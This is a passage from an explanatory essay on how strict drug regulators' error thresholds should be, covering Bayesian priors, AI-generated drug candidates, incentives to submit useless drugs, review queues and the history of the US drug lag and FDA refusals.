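The chance that the drug works matters as much as the harms. Statisticians call this chance, assessed before the trial, the prior, and the base rate for similar drugs is a natural starting point for it. The next table is a new calculation from Montazerhodjat and Lo's formula in which only the prior changes, with 1,027 patients per group throughout.

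| Chance that the drug works | Critical value | Best Type I rate | Type II rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 27.5% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 1.37 | 8.5% | 7.2% |
| 1% | 2.22 | 1.3% | 27.0% |

If only one candidate in a hundred works, the best test for a pancreatic cancer drug is stricter than the usual one, even though the disease is deadly. Allowing the trial's size to vary changes the middle row most. At a prior of 10 per cent, the best trial then has about 1,700 patients per group and a Type I error rate just under 4 per cent, close to the usual rule.

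Montazerhodjat and Lo report that if the prior probability that the drug works is raised to 60 per cent, the best Type I rate is 51.2 per cent. The trial would shrink to roughly 700 patients per group, and about half of all useless drugs would pass. By the same formula, the FDA would do better to approve the drug untested, which has an expected loss of 635 units, against about 700 with the trial. With these inputs, the trial stops being worthwhile once the drug's chance of working exceeds about 56 per cent. Few regulators would release an untested cancer drug because it was slightly more likely than not to work, so the inputs need a closer look.

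### Where the inputs go wrong

The biggest problem is the value assigned to the harm of refusing a good drug. Montazerhodjat and Lo set it equal to the whole burden of the disease, as if the drug would eliminate pancreatic cancer. Yet they also assume an effect of an eighth of a standard deviation, which would leave the average treated patient better off than only 55 per cent of untreated ones. If such a drug removed a tenth of the burden, c₂ would be 0.071, and the best Type I error rate in the same trial would fall from 27.5 to about 8 per cent.

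The assumed loss from delay, on the other hand, is probably too low. If a drug stays useful for twenty years, 4 per cent of its benefit is ten months' worth, but Phase 3 adds 26 months on average, by Sertkaya and Berger's figures. With a 26-month delay and no other change, the trial's expected loss would rise to about 1,230 units, well above the 793 for approving the drug untested at even odds. The argument for skipping the trial came from treating a slightly helpful drug as a cure, and it fails once both inputs are corrected. The expected loss is then about 250 units with the trial and about 800 for approving or refusing the drug without one.

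Using one figure, 0.07, for the harm of every useless drug is also crude. It is an average over people whom medical treatment has injured, so it is probably too high for a well-tolerated pill and may be too low for a toxic chemotherapy. If the harm were five times as large, the best Type I rate for the pancreatic drug would be about 12 per cent instead of 27.5. If it were a tenth as large, the best rate for a diabetes drug would be about 4.4 per cent instead of 1.3. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest setting the figure with evidence from a drug's own early trials.

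The disease figures are averages too. Prostate cancer scores low because most of the 3.7 million American men who had it were not close to death, so the 1.2 per cent limit would be far too strict for a drug meant for men whose cancer has spread. Montazerhodjat and Lo acknowledge that they lacked data on such subgroups. Patients may also give the two errors different weights from those based on the tables of disease burden.

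An even prior is reasonable for a typical drug in Phase 3 trials, where Teslo puts the success rate at 58 per cent, but not for a molecule that has just left the laboratory. Montazerhodjat and Lo call an even prior "highly inefficient" when better information exists. The FDA usually has such information, because it sees confidential results from many companies.

Real drugs also don't divide into those that work and those that do nothing. The statistician Andrew Gelman objects to that division in *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (2026) because effects vary between people and the size of the average effect is what matters. The assumed size strongly affects the length of the trial. If the pancreatic drug's effect were σ/2 instead of σ/8, 64 patients per group would give the same error rates as 1,027, and the harm from delay would nearly vanish. A regulator who expects small effects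 will make patients wait a long time for a drug with a large effect, unless the trial can stop early.

### Waiting, reversing and approving in part

The value of information from a trial is the harm it avoids compared with the best decision the regulator could make without it. In the pancreatic example, this value depends heavily on the prior. The table uses Montazerhodjat and Lo's original inputs and the same trial of 1,027 patients per group.

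| Chance that the drug works | Cost of approving untested | Cost of refusing untested | Cost with the trial | Value of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 793 | 8,048 | 687 | 106 |
| 10% | 1,428 | 1,610 | 368 | 1,060 |
| 1% | 1,571 | 161 | 142 | 19 |

The trial is most useful at 10 per cent, where approving and refusing would do nearly the same harm and the regulator would otherwise have to guess. At 1 per cent it is hardly worth running, because refusing outright is almost as good.

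These figures treat every decision as permanent. If the FDA instead withdrew a useless drug after four of its twenty years on the market, the harm of approving it would fall to a fifth, and the best Type I rate in the same trial would rise from 27.5 to about 49 per cent. But refusals can be temporary too. If a company whose good drug failed could run another trial and win approval four years later, the harm of refusal would also fall to a fifth, and the best rate would return to 27.5 per cent. Reversibility therefore favours early approval only if regulators correct wrongful approvals faster than wrongful refusals.

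A wrong approval or refusal may not be corrected later. Once patients can get a drug from their doctor, they have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo, so approval can prevent researchers from gathering the evidence needed to reverse it. A company may also abandon a drug after a wrong refusal, which makes that error permanent. Correcting either error also does not help patients who have already died.

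Some researchers would replace the single yes-or-no decision with a series of smaller ones. *Adaptive licensing* (Eichler, Oye and colleagues, 2012) describes a process in which regulators admit their uncertainty, collect data in stages and review the licence as they learn. The economist Charles Manski goes further and would let only some patients have the drug at first. His *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice, With Application To Drug Approval* (2007) bases this proposal on regret, the gap between the result of a decision and the result of the best decision available.

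The pancreatic figures illustrate his rule. Suppose a fraction x of patients get the drug. If it works, the rest each lose 0.71, so the average regret is 0.71 × (1 − x). If it is useless, the average regret is 0.07 × x. To keep the larger of the two as small as possible, a cautious regulator makes them equal, at x = 0.71/(0.71 + 0.07), or 91 per cent. With the smaller benefit of 0.071, the fraction is about 50 per cent.

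This rule needs no prior, which helps when nobody knows how often a new kind of drug works. A regulator who minimised expected loss and ignored the chance to learn would never divide patients in this way, because treating everyone or no one always has the lowest expected loss. But dividing patients lets doctors compare the two groups and adjust the fraction treated as results come in.

Manski told the National Academies that society would ideally assign all patients at random to the new drug or the old treatment. His second-best proposal is adaptive partial approval. The FDA would license a company to sell a limited quantity of the new drug for a limited time while Phase 3 trials are running. The company would report its results as they arrived, and stronger evidence would allow more sales, until the FDA could make a final decision. In *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval* (2009), Manski argues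 that early sales would also encourage companies to run longer studies, which could limit problems like those with Vioxx, a painkiller that turned out to raise the risk of heart attacks.

Manski's proposal is for cases where the regulator does not know whether a drug is beneficial or harmful. The blog Healthcare Economist objects that a limit on sales is hard to justify if the drug is beneficial, and that the company should not sell it at all if it may be harmful. That would be a good objection only if the regulator knew which kind of drug it had. The blog's practical objections are harder to answer. Insurers might refuse to pay until the final decision, and longer trials would make drugs more expensive to develop. The limited supply could also go to patients with money or well-connected doctors, and comparing them with everyone else would teach researchers much less than random allocation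 would.

*Optimal Conditional Drug Approval* (Lopomo, Ridley and colleagues, 2024) supports part of Manski's idea with a formal model in which companies know more than the regulator about what testing will cost. In this model, the best policy can be to approve a drug conditionally even when its expected effectiveness is low, and sometimes for only a share of patients. Conditional sales help pay for the later trials.

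### How an AI prediction could count

A credible prediction that a drug works would raise the prior. To lift a drug's chance of working from 10 to 50 per cent, an AI model would have to predict success nine times as often for drugs that work as for drugs that do not. In the pancreatic trial, the best Type I error rate would then rise from 8.5 to 27.5 per cent.

If the FDA trusted the prediction and it was worthless, the drug's true chance of working would still be 10 per cent. About 71 per cent of the drugs the FDA approved on such predictions would be useless, compared with 45 per cent if it had assumed a 10 per cent chance from the start. Researchers can learn how accurate a model's predictions are only by following many drugs through trials, including some that the model rated poorly, and few AI-discovered drugs have got far enough for that.

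In January 2026, the FDA published non-binding draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, on how companies could use such prior information. In a Bayesian trial, statisticians combine the prior with the trial's data to get a posterior probability, for example a 98 per cent chance that the drug's benefit exceeds some minimum. The company and the FDA agree beforehand how high this probability has to be.

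The draft describes several ways to set that level. A company can choose it to keep the Type I error rate at 2.5 per cent, as most Bayesian trials have done. If the prior fairly summarises the existing evidence, the company and the FDA can instead ask whether a 2 per cent chance that the drug is ineffective is small enough. They can also choose the level that minimises expected loss, counting the harm from both types of error. This is essentially Montazerhodjat and Lo's method. Witold Więcek (2026) notes in *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* that the FDA gives it a single paragraph, and doubts that anyone could confidently build a trial on that.

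Companies have already used priors from earlier trials. Rebyota, which is made from donated stool, prevents a dangerous gut infection from coming back. Its makers combined the results of its Phase 3 trial with those of a Phase 2 trial of the same product, and the FDA approved it in 2022. The FDA also lists laboratory data, records from ordinary care and expert opinion as possible sources for a prior, but it wants them to be reliable and relevant to the patients in the new trial. It prefers data on individual patients and considers randomised comparisons safer to borrow from. An AI prediction based on cells and animals would have trouble meeting those standards.

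Even good outside evidence usually needs discounting. The FDA gives the example of a drug that has already succeeded in adults and is now being tested in children. If the adult results counted in full, the drug could pass before any child had taken it. AI makes this risk worse, because a model can simulate as many patients as its owner likes. One solution is a mixture prior, which might give 30 per cent weight to the AI's prediction and 70 per cent to a prior that assumes almost nothing. The prediction then gains weight if the trial's results resemble it and loses most of its influence if they conflict.

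The FDA also suggests expressing a prior as an equivalent number of patients. If a prediction counted as 200 patients, a company planning a trial of 2,000 could perhaps enrol 1,800. That would save some time, but the smaller trial would be less likely to reveal rare harms, which a prediction of benefit does not cover.

Statisticians disagree about whether the FDA should relax the Type I limit when a trial uses outside evidence. Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek, in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, support the change because the Type I rate describes what would happen if the drug had no effect, which strong prior evidence may already make unlikely. *Guide to the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance 2026* (Viele, 2026), a commentary from a firm that designs such trials, adds that borrowing outside evidence lowers the Type I rate when that evidence matches the new trial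 and can raise it greatly when the two diverge. The usual rule is based only on the worst case, which the outside evidence suggests is improbable.

That argument depends on the quality of the outside evidence. Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and Kopp-Schneider (2020), in *A decision-theoretic approach to Bayesian clinical trial design*, warn that conflict between the prior and the new data can harm a trial's error rates. *Statistical significance and its critics* (2022) discusses the related case of researchers who check a Bayesian trial's results repeatedly and stop as soon as the results look good. This makes a false success more likely, and the posterior probability does not reflect the increase.

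Four other statisticians, Scott Evans, Thomas Fleming, Holly Janes and Lori Dodd, worry that trials will lose objectivity if companies supply their own priors. Gelman accepts that a bad prior can produce a bad answer, but replies that companies already choose much of a trial's design, including the effect size they plan for. He and his co-authors want every company to state its prior clearly and let reviewers see how much it changes the result. A reader of Gelman's blog saw a conflict of interest in companies choosing their own priors and suggested that the FDA tell them which prior to use.

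Viele asks how the FDA, if it made the choice, would treat two companies alike when its experts hold different beliefs, and what would happen to an agreed prior if the reviewers changed halfway through a trial. The same difficulty applies to the harms, though a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide offers some precedent. It used a formula that weighed the drug's benefits against its side effects. Viele would also like the FDA to judge a trial design by how many future patients it saves, which would take into account the harm that delay does to patients.

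## What changes when AI multiplies the candidates

The pancreatic cancer example concerned a single drug, but regulators, journals and drug companies evaluate many candidates over time. A test that is reliable for one group of candidates can be unreliable for another.

Suppose every candidate drug goes through one trial with a Type I error rate of 2.5 per cent, and a drug that works has an 80 per cent chance of passing. The table shows the results for four streams.

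| Candidates | Share that work (base rate) | Good drugs that pass | Useless drugs that pass | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 80 | 22.5 | 22% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 80 | 247.5 | 76% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 800 | 225 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 320 | 15 | 4.5% |

In the first row, 100 drugs work and 80 of them pass, along with 2.5 per cent of the 900 useless ones. In the second, AI adds 9,000 useless candidates. Patients get no additional cures, and three-quarters of the approved drugs do nothing for them. In the third, AI produces ten times as many candidates without changing their quality, so the share of wrong approvals stays at 22 per cent. In the last, there are as many candidates as in the first row, but four times as many work.

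How strict a regulator should be therefore depends on whether AI produces better candidates or only more of them. To keep wrong approvals at 22 per cent in the second stream, a regulator would have to cut the Type I rate to about 0.23 per cent, and each trial would need about 70 per cent more patients to keep its 80 per cent chance of detecting a good drug. In the last stream, the regulator could raise the rate to 15 per cent and run trials less than half the size. AI-designed drugs have so far succeeded in Phase 2 about as often as other drugs, a result closer to the third row than the fourth.

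Running a second trial of the drugs that pass the first is often cheaper than making every trial stricter. In the second stream, about 328 drugs would need retesting. About 64 good drugs and 6 useless ones would pass again, so only 9 per cent of approvals would be wrong. But 16 good drugs would be lost, and the other 64 would take longer to approve unless the two trials ran at the same time.

### The contamination trap

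The base rate can fall even if the AI gets no worse, because each success leaves one fewer discovery to make. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, model an AI system that generates candidates, checks them, keeps those that pass and retrains on them. When new discoveries are rare, the ratio of errors to discoveries among the newly accepted results is approximately:

errors per discovery = δU / (rM)

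Here M is the chance that a candidate is valid and new, and U is the chance that it is invalid. The remaining candidates repeat earlier discoveries. r is the share of valid new candidates that pass the check, and δ is the share of invalid ones that pass (the Type I rate).

Suppose r is 80 per cent, δ is 2.5 per cent and U stays at 90 per cent. If one candidate in ten is a new discovery, the system accepts about 0.3 errors per discovery. That rises to 2.8 if one in a hundred is a new discovery, and to 28 if one in a thousand is. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap. Better checking alone can prevent it only if the system's Type I rate falls as fast as the share of candidates that are new discoveries.

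Retraining can make the problem worse, because a system that learns from an accepted error may generate more like it. But the trap is not inevitable. The ratio of invalid candidates to new discoveries stays the same if both become rarer at the same rate, and human experts can direct the search towards areas where more remains to be found. The trap does not arise for formal proofs, where δ is essentially zero. Drug discovery is vulnerable because it relies on noisy experiments to test molecules, but we cannot use the model to estimate how close the field is to running out of easy finds.

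Avestimehr and colleagues also show that expensive verification caps the rate of discovery. If a laboratory checks everything it generates, its expected number of discoveries is:

discoveries = budget × rM / (cost of generating + cost of checking)

Suppose a trial costs $50 million. A budget of $5 billion is enough to design and test 98 candidates if each costs $1 million to design, and 100 if AI designs them for free. Free designs would increase the number of discoveries by about 2 per cent, whereas doubling the share of designs that work would double the number of discoveries. This calculation leaves out how long checking takes, so it cannot be used to estimate how many patients die in the meantime.

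### Who chooses to apply

The base rate depends on what companies expect the regulator to do, as well as on the candidates themselves. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, analyse a game in which a company knows more about its product than the regulator does. After each experiment, the company can apply for approval, run another experiment or give up. In this game, the regulator can deter the worst products, but it cannot reliably screen out those just below its standard.

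The effect of expensive experiments on a regulator's errors depends on how long a company has been testing. Early on, the expense tempts a company with a weak product to apply after one good result, so the regulator rejects more early applications and approves fewer bad products. After long testing, the regulator approves more readily, because a company that has kept paying for expensive experiments appears confident. When experiments are cheap, a company that did not apply early may have had poor results, since it could easily have tested its product and applied by then.

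FDA records partly support this theory. Among drugs that spent more than ten years in development at experienced companies, greater company experience was associated with fewer later withdrawals in other rich countries, as Carpenter and Ting predicted. They expected the opposite pattern after short development, but it was statistically significant in only one sample, of 18 drugs.

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, treat a trial as a contract. The company pays for the trial, and the result determines how much profit the regulator lets it make. Consider a company that knows its drug is useless. The trial costs C, approval would bring a profit of R before that cost, and the drug has a chance α of passing by luck. The company's expected gain is αR − C, so applying pays whenever:

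α > C / R

When a useless drug has the usual 2.5 per cent chance of passing, it is worth submitting if approval would bring more than 40 times the cost of the trial. Bates and colleagues give an example with a looser 5 per cent test and a $10 million trial. A company with a useless drug loses $5 million on average if approval is worth $100 million, but gains $40 million on average if approval is worth $1 billion. If there were twenty useless drugs for every good one and all of them entered trials, 56 per cent of the approved drugs would be useless.

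They also examine three simplified versions of the FDA's rules, assuming the trials cost $50 million in total. The break-even profits in the table follow from their figures.

| Evidence required | Chance that a useless drug passes | Profit above which applying pays |
|---|---|---|
| Success in both of two trials | 0.0625% | $80 billion |
| One trial with a strong result | 0.5% | $10 billion |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | $1 billion |

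Bates and colleagues assume that an approved drug typically earns a profit of $1 billion to $10 billion. At that profit, the first rule deters nearly everyone, while the last rule, which is looser than the FDA's normal practice, deters almost nobody.

The economist Aleksey Tetenov had earlier used the same condition to choose the Type I rate. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (2016) shows that a regulator can keep out companies with bad products by setting the rate at the trial's cost divided by the benefit of approval. Tetenov puts this at about 15 per cent for an average Phase 3 trial, which implies that approval is worth less than seven times the trial's cost. The figures Bates and colleagues use imply 5 per cent or less. Much of the disagreement comes from the inputs, since published estimates of Phase 3 costs run from $20 million to about $300 million. *Incentive-Theoretic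 Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) recommends a rate strictly below Tetenov's ratio. At such a rate, a company's decision to pay for a trial is some evidence that it believes in the drug.

Strict testing is reasonable if there could be many bad proposals, according to a summary of Tetenov's argument by Cemmap, the research centre that published it. AI makes many bad proposals more likely. It could also make trials cheaper, which would weaken the deterrent against testing useless drugs. If the cost of a trial halves, the highest Type I error rate that keeps those drugs out also halves.

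This is a serious problem for the lenient thresholds that Montazerhodjat and Lo derived for deadly diseases. Bates and colleagues object that the later version of that analysis ignores how companies would respond. At a Type I rate of 27.9 per cent, submitting a useless drug pays once approval is worth more than 3.6 times the cost of the trial. The threshold was justified by assuming that a drug has an even chance of working, and that assumption would no longer hold if companies submitted useless drugs for profit.

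Few companies know for certain that a drug is useless, but the problem can arise even when they are honest. With a $50 million trial, a $1 billion profit and the usual error rates, testing is profitable on average if the drug has just over a 3 per cent chance of working. A company with thousands of AI designs could sincerely hope that each would work and still send regulators mostly useless drugs. These calculations leave out lawsuits and reputational damage, which would discourage some applications.

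Deterrence can also keep good drugs from patients. A drug with a 10 per cent chance of working is worth testing to its maker only if approval would bring in almost ten times the trial's cost, so a promising treatment for few patients may never enter a trial. Regulators who want such drugs would have to lower the maker's trial costs or increase the reward for approval.

*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the contract to evidence that builds up over time. It uses a score that starts at 1 and, if the drug is useless, averages no more than 1 no matter when the company chooses to stop collecting evidence. One such score is how many times more likely the results are if the drug works than if it does not. A useless drug has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching a score of 20, and at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching 200.

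A regulator could therefore let a company that paid $50 million for its trial earn up to $500 million once the score reached 20, and another $5 billion once it reached 200. Each reward is worth at most $25 million on average to a company with a useless drug, so together they do no more than repay the cost of the trial. A good drug reaches some patients before the trial ends. This gives Manski's partial approval a safeguard against companies that apply in the hope of a lucky result, but the FDA would need a way to limit profits, which it does not currently do. The rule also does not account for how much a useless drug harms patients during early sales.

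### When checking becomes a queue

Even if every applicant is honest, a flood of candidates can delay the good ones. Imagine a review team that needs a month on average for each application and takes them one at a time. If applications arrive at random and vary in difficulty, the simplest standard model of a queue gives:

average time to a decision = average review time / (1 − share of capacity in use)

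When the team is busy half the time, a decision takes two months. At 80 per cent of capacity it takes five months, at 95 per cent twenty months, and at 99 per cent more than eight years. A 19 per cent increase in applications is enough to take the team from 80 to 95 per cent and quadruple the wait. Beyond full capacity, the backlog grows indefinitely. Ma describes the same limit for scientific papers, where filtering works only if the number of papers multiplied by the effort needed to check each one stays within what the community can handle.

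The FDA makes nearly all its decisions on time, and companies pay fees that help fund its reviewers, so its capacity can grow with demand. AI-designed drugs are more likely to wait for trials than for FDA review. A Phase 3 trial enrolls 630 patients on average, so testing 10,000 candidates in one trial each would take 6.3 million volunteers.

Journals can avoid a queue by leaving papers unchecked. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models readers who ignore, check or trust each paper according to the author's reputation. They check authors with middling reputations, because checking isn't worthwhile when someone is almost always right or almost always wrong. As AI reduces the effort of writing, readers have more papers to divide the same attention among, and this middle group shrinks. When writing takes no effort, readers still check as many papers as before, but these are a negligible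 share of the total. If a false result does twice as much harm as a true one does good, readers then trust authors who are right more than two-thirds of the time and ignore everyone else.

Correct results from unknown researchers are then lost, and mistakes by famous researchers get through. There is evidence that reputation already has this effect. Kuhle cites an experiment in which 23 per cent of referees recommended rejecting a paper when it named only its Nobel laureate co-author, compared with 65 per cent when it named only the junior one. The trend would reverse if AI reduced the work of checking papers faster than the work of writing them.

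Reviewers can make better use of scarce capacity by changing the order in which they check candidates. Suppose three drugs are waiting for the same team, in the order shown. The figures are invented.

| Drug | Months to check | Chance it works | Deaths prevented per month if it works | Expected deaths prevented per month | Expected gain per month of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5% | 40 | 2 | 0.3 |
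| B | 12 | 50% | 20 | 10 | 0.8 |
| C | 3 | 40% | 15 | 6 | 2.0 |

If the team reviews the drugs in order of arrival, A is ready after 6 months, B after 18 and C after 21. Multiplying each wait by the expected deaths the drug would prevent per month, then adding the results, gives 318 lives lost to delay. Reviewing the drugs that would save the most lives first reduces the loss to 252. The best order is C, B, A, from highest to lowest in the last column, which reduces the loss to 210. That is 108 fewer deaths than in order of arrival, with the same 21 months of work and the same standard for every drug.

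Checking one drug makes all the others wait. A short check delays the others only briefly, so it can make sense to do it first even if a slower one would save more people. The FDA already applies a rough version of this idea in its priority reviews, which it grants based on how much a drug might improve treatment.

Ranking would give companies a reason to exaggerate their drugs' benefits, and a treatment for a rare disease could wait indefinitely as more valuable candidates kept arriving. An agency could reserve some of its capacity for the drugs that had waited longest, though it would then save fewer lives overall.

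### When a cheap check is enough

Some candidates may not need the full check. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies AI systems that can test an answer in two ways. One check uses few resources and gives a score between 0 and 1, while the other uses more but is reliable. Under the paper's best policy, the system accepts answers that score above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and sends the rest for the reliable check.

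This saves work only if the scores are calibrated and sharp. Calibrated means that, for example, 70 per cent of the answers scoring 0.7 are correct. Sharp means that many scores lie near 0 or 1. A checker that gave every answer the average success rate would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them.

Kiyani and colleagues also send a small random sample of the confident cases for the expensive check. Without this audit, the system would have no way to detect wrong answers it had accepted or right ones it had rejected. It uses the results to adjust its thresholds, which keeps both error rates close to their chosen limits over a long run, even if the cheap check is poor or the questions change.

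In tests on small Sudoku puzzles, applying the thorough check to every step solved 44.2 per cent of them, with 5.32 thorough checks per puzzle. The two-threshold method solved 43.1 per cent with 2.87 thorough checks, 46 per cent fewer. The quick check alone solved 33.6 per cent. On hard mathematics problems, the scores were less decisive. The method solved 60 per cent with 2 thorough checks per problem, compared with 63.5 per cent with 2.8 when every answer got one.

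For a drug, the upper threshold would mean approval without a trial, and a single wrong acceptance could harm thousands of people. The lower threshold is much safer to adopt, because a company can use a cheap check to decide which drugs to test first. Suppose the company can run only 1,000 trials on the stream of 10,000 candidates, of which 1 per cent work. If it picks candidates at random, about 8 good drugs and 25 useless ones pass. Now suppose a laboratory test or an AI model first keeps 90 per cent of the good drugs and removes 90 per cent of the useless ones. If the company picks from the remaining candidates, about 67 good drugs and 23 useless ones pass. The trial is as strict as before, but patients get about eight times as many drugs that work.

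No such filter exists yet for whether a new kind of drug will help patients. A filter built from the same data as the model that designed the drugs could share that model's mistakes, and would then remove few of the useless drugs. Kuhle cites a study of more than 350 language models in which, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time. Agreement between two AI systems is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between an AI system and an experiment.

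## What happened when drug review became faster

The calculations so far have relied on assumed harms and success rates. The history of US drug review provides a rougher test, because the country has reviewed drugs both slowly and quickly. For decades after a 1962 law required proof of effectiveness, new drugs tended to reach Americans later than Britons. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and companies now submit most new drugs to the FDA before any other regulator. Nobody assigned drugs at random to slow or fast review, so researchers have had to compare countries, periods and drugs that also differ in other ways.

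### The American drug lag

The drug lag is the time between a drug's availability in one country and its availability in another. The clinical pharmacologist William Wardell measured it for 1962 to 1971 in *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973). Nearly four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States. Of the drugs that reached both countries at different times, about twice as many reached Britain first as reached the United States first. Time's *The Drug Lag* reported that, of the 180 new drugs compared, 21 had first become available only in the United States, while the FDA had not authorised 77. The lag was worst for a few groups of drugs, including those for the heart, lungs and gut. The heart drugs included beta-blockers, the subject of some well-known estimates of deaths from delay.

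Wardell (1974), in *Therapeutic implications of the drug lag*, asked whether the benefits of Britain's more permissive policy on new drugs had outweighed the harms. Britons suffered more toxicity from new drugs because they had more of them. But new drugs caused only a tiny part of all drug toxicity, and the older drugs they replaced would have done some of that harm anyway. Wardell saw no appreciable loss from ineffective drugs and clear gains from useful ones, and concluded that Britain had benefited overall.

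Wardell admitted there were few ways to measure a drug's benefit to a whole population, so his assessment was more a judgement than a calculation. Britain also combined easier approval with closer monitoring of drugs after they went on sale. A country that copied only the easier approval could get a worse result.

The lag lasted well into the 1980s. *The drug lag*, an update covering 1977 to 1987, reports that the United States trailed Britain by an average of 1.9 years in both halves of the period. The lag was 5.1 years for respiratory drugs but only 0.8 years for drugs against infections. By then 70 drugs were available only in Britain and 54 only in the United States, a much smaller imbalance than in the 1960s.

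### Peltzman's before-and-after study

The economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) compared the years before and after the 1962 law to assess whether it was worth its cost. Companies introduced an average of 42 drugs a year with a new active ingredient from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Other new drugs, mainly new combinations of old ingredients, fell from an average of 298 a year to 94. Peltzman used the size of the drug market to predict how many drugs companies would have introduced without the law, and blamed the law for the shortfall.

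Peltzman looked at sales to judge whether the missing drugs would have been useful. If many of the drugs sold before 1962 had been ineffective, doctors should have learned this from experience and prescribed them less. He found little sign of that, and concluded that patients lost far more from the absence of good drugs than they saved by not buying bad ones.

McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) soon criticized Peltzman's study in a comment that shared its title, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. One serious problem is the study's assumption that doctors learn quickly which drugs work. Doctors had kept prescribing drugs that the FDA's review of pre-1962 products later found ineffective, so steady sales are weak evidence that a drug helps patients.

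A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the law's effect from that of the thalidomide disaster, which led to the law and probably made companies and doctors more cautious. Other economists later used Britain as a control, since the American law did not govern drugs sold there. British companies became less productive too, but their decline was smaller, which suggests the law caused only part of the American decline.

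In a 1977 essay, the political scientist David Seidman wrote that officials and their advisers had given such studies an "exceedingly chilly" reception. He pointed out that nobody knew the risks and benefits of regulation precisely, and that people might disagree about the values used to weigh them.

### Late applications and slow reviews

A drug can arrive late because the regulator is slow or because the company applied late. Early studies of the drug lag measured only the total delay. *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays* measures the two causes separately for 241 drugs that American or European regulators approved between 2014 and 2018. It tracks each drug's applications in five jurisdictions until the end of 2022.

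| Jurisdiction | Share of the drugs submitted there | Average delay in applying, compared with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 98% | – |
| European Union | 85% | 1.5 months |
| Canada | 71% | about 6 months |
| Japan | 49% | about 10 months |
| Australia | 63% | about 16 months |

Companies applied to the FDA first for 70 per cent of the drugs. Regulators differed less in how long they took to review an application than in when they received it. The median review took 9.2 months in Japan, 9.6 in the United States and 14.1 in the European Union, with the other two regulators in between. Japan had the fastest reviews, but companies never applied there for half of the drugs and applied late for many others, which hiring more Japanese reviewers would do little to change.

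The American advantage is smaller for the drugs that matter most. Companies applied for approval about six months earlier, on average, for drugs that Canadian, French or German assessors rated a moderate or large improvement on existing treatment than for other drugs. In Canada they applied for 94 per cent of such drugs and 63 per cent of the rest. A country that lacks a tenth of new drugs may therefore lose much less than a tenth of their benefit.

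Companies may apply late where prices are low or the market is small, but regulators can also cause late applications by asking for extra evidence. The Australian figure is the least certain because nearly half of the submission dates there were missing.

### Why the FDA turned drugs down

Leonard Sacks and colleagues at the FDA read the agency's letters to companies to find out why it had refused their drugs. Their paper, *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (2014), covered 302 drugs with new active ingredients that companies first submitted between 2000 and 2012. The FDA approved 151 in the first round and another 71 by mid-2013, leaving 80 without approval.

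For the 71 drugs that won approval later, the median delay after the first refusal was 435 days, longer than a normal review. Delays ranged from 47 days to six and a half years. If a drug had worked and been safe enough from the start, the delay harmed patients who needed it. In other cases, the company may have used the time to find a safer dose or run a trial that settled a real doubt.

The reasons for refusal varied, and one application could have several:

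| Problem | Drugs, out of 151 refused in the first round |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the right dose | 24 |
| Trial measured something that did not show a meaningful benefit | 20 |
| Different measures of benefit gave inconsistent results | 20 |
| Drug worked less well than the standard treatment | 20 |
| Results differed between trials, sites or groups of patients | 17 |
| Trial patients were unlike those who would use the drug | 11 |

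Another 23 drugs had satisfactory evidence of safety and effectiveness but failed review because of problems with manufacturing or labelling. Patients had to wait for these drugs, though the delay might have protected them from a badly made one.

The FDA had found the evidence of effectiveness inadequate for 76 per cent of the drugs that never won approval, but for only 39 per cent of those that won it later. Safety problems were about equally common in both groups. In 11 cases, more patients had died on the new drug than on the comparison treatment, and none of those drugs won approval during the study.

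If the FDA had approved all 302 drugs at the first attempt, patients would have had 71 drugs sooner, by a median of 14 months. They would also have had 80 drugs that the FDA had not approved by the end of the study, 61 of which lacked adequate evidence of effectiveness. Some of the 80 may have been good drugs that their makers gave up on, which would be Type II errors, but nobody can count these because their makers didn't finish testing them. A few others probably won approval later, since companies that first applied in 2012 had little time to try again before the study ended.

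Companies could have prevented many refusals by studying more doses or agreeing with the FDA beforehand on what to measure. Uncertainty about dose was the most common problem in the table, which matters for anyone who wants to use AI to skip a dose-selection study, as Sanofi did with its asthma drug lunsekimig. First-round approval has since become more common. Sacks and colleagues reported rates of 68 per cent for priority applications and 40 per cent for standard ones, while the FDA's preliminary figures for fiscal 2024 are 76 and 68 per cent. Companies may have learned what the agency wants, or the agency may have become easier to satisfy.

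Slow review, like slow trials, can also discourage companies from developing drugs. *Regulatory Review Time and Pharmaceutical R&D* (Chorniy, Bailey and colleagues, 2020) studied drugs approved between 1999 and 2005, whose reviews lasted 466 days on average. In disease areas where reviews took twice as long, companies had about six fewer drugs in development, or about one fewer for every two and a half months of extra review. Some diseases may be harder, though, which would both slow reviewers and deter companies.

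### What the user fees were worth

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992 let the FDA collect fees from companies and set targets for how quickly it should decide. Over the next decade the typical time to approval fell from about two years to little more than one. Economists have used the law as a natural experiment, an event that changes one thing (here the speed of review) without researchers arranging it.

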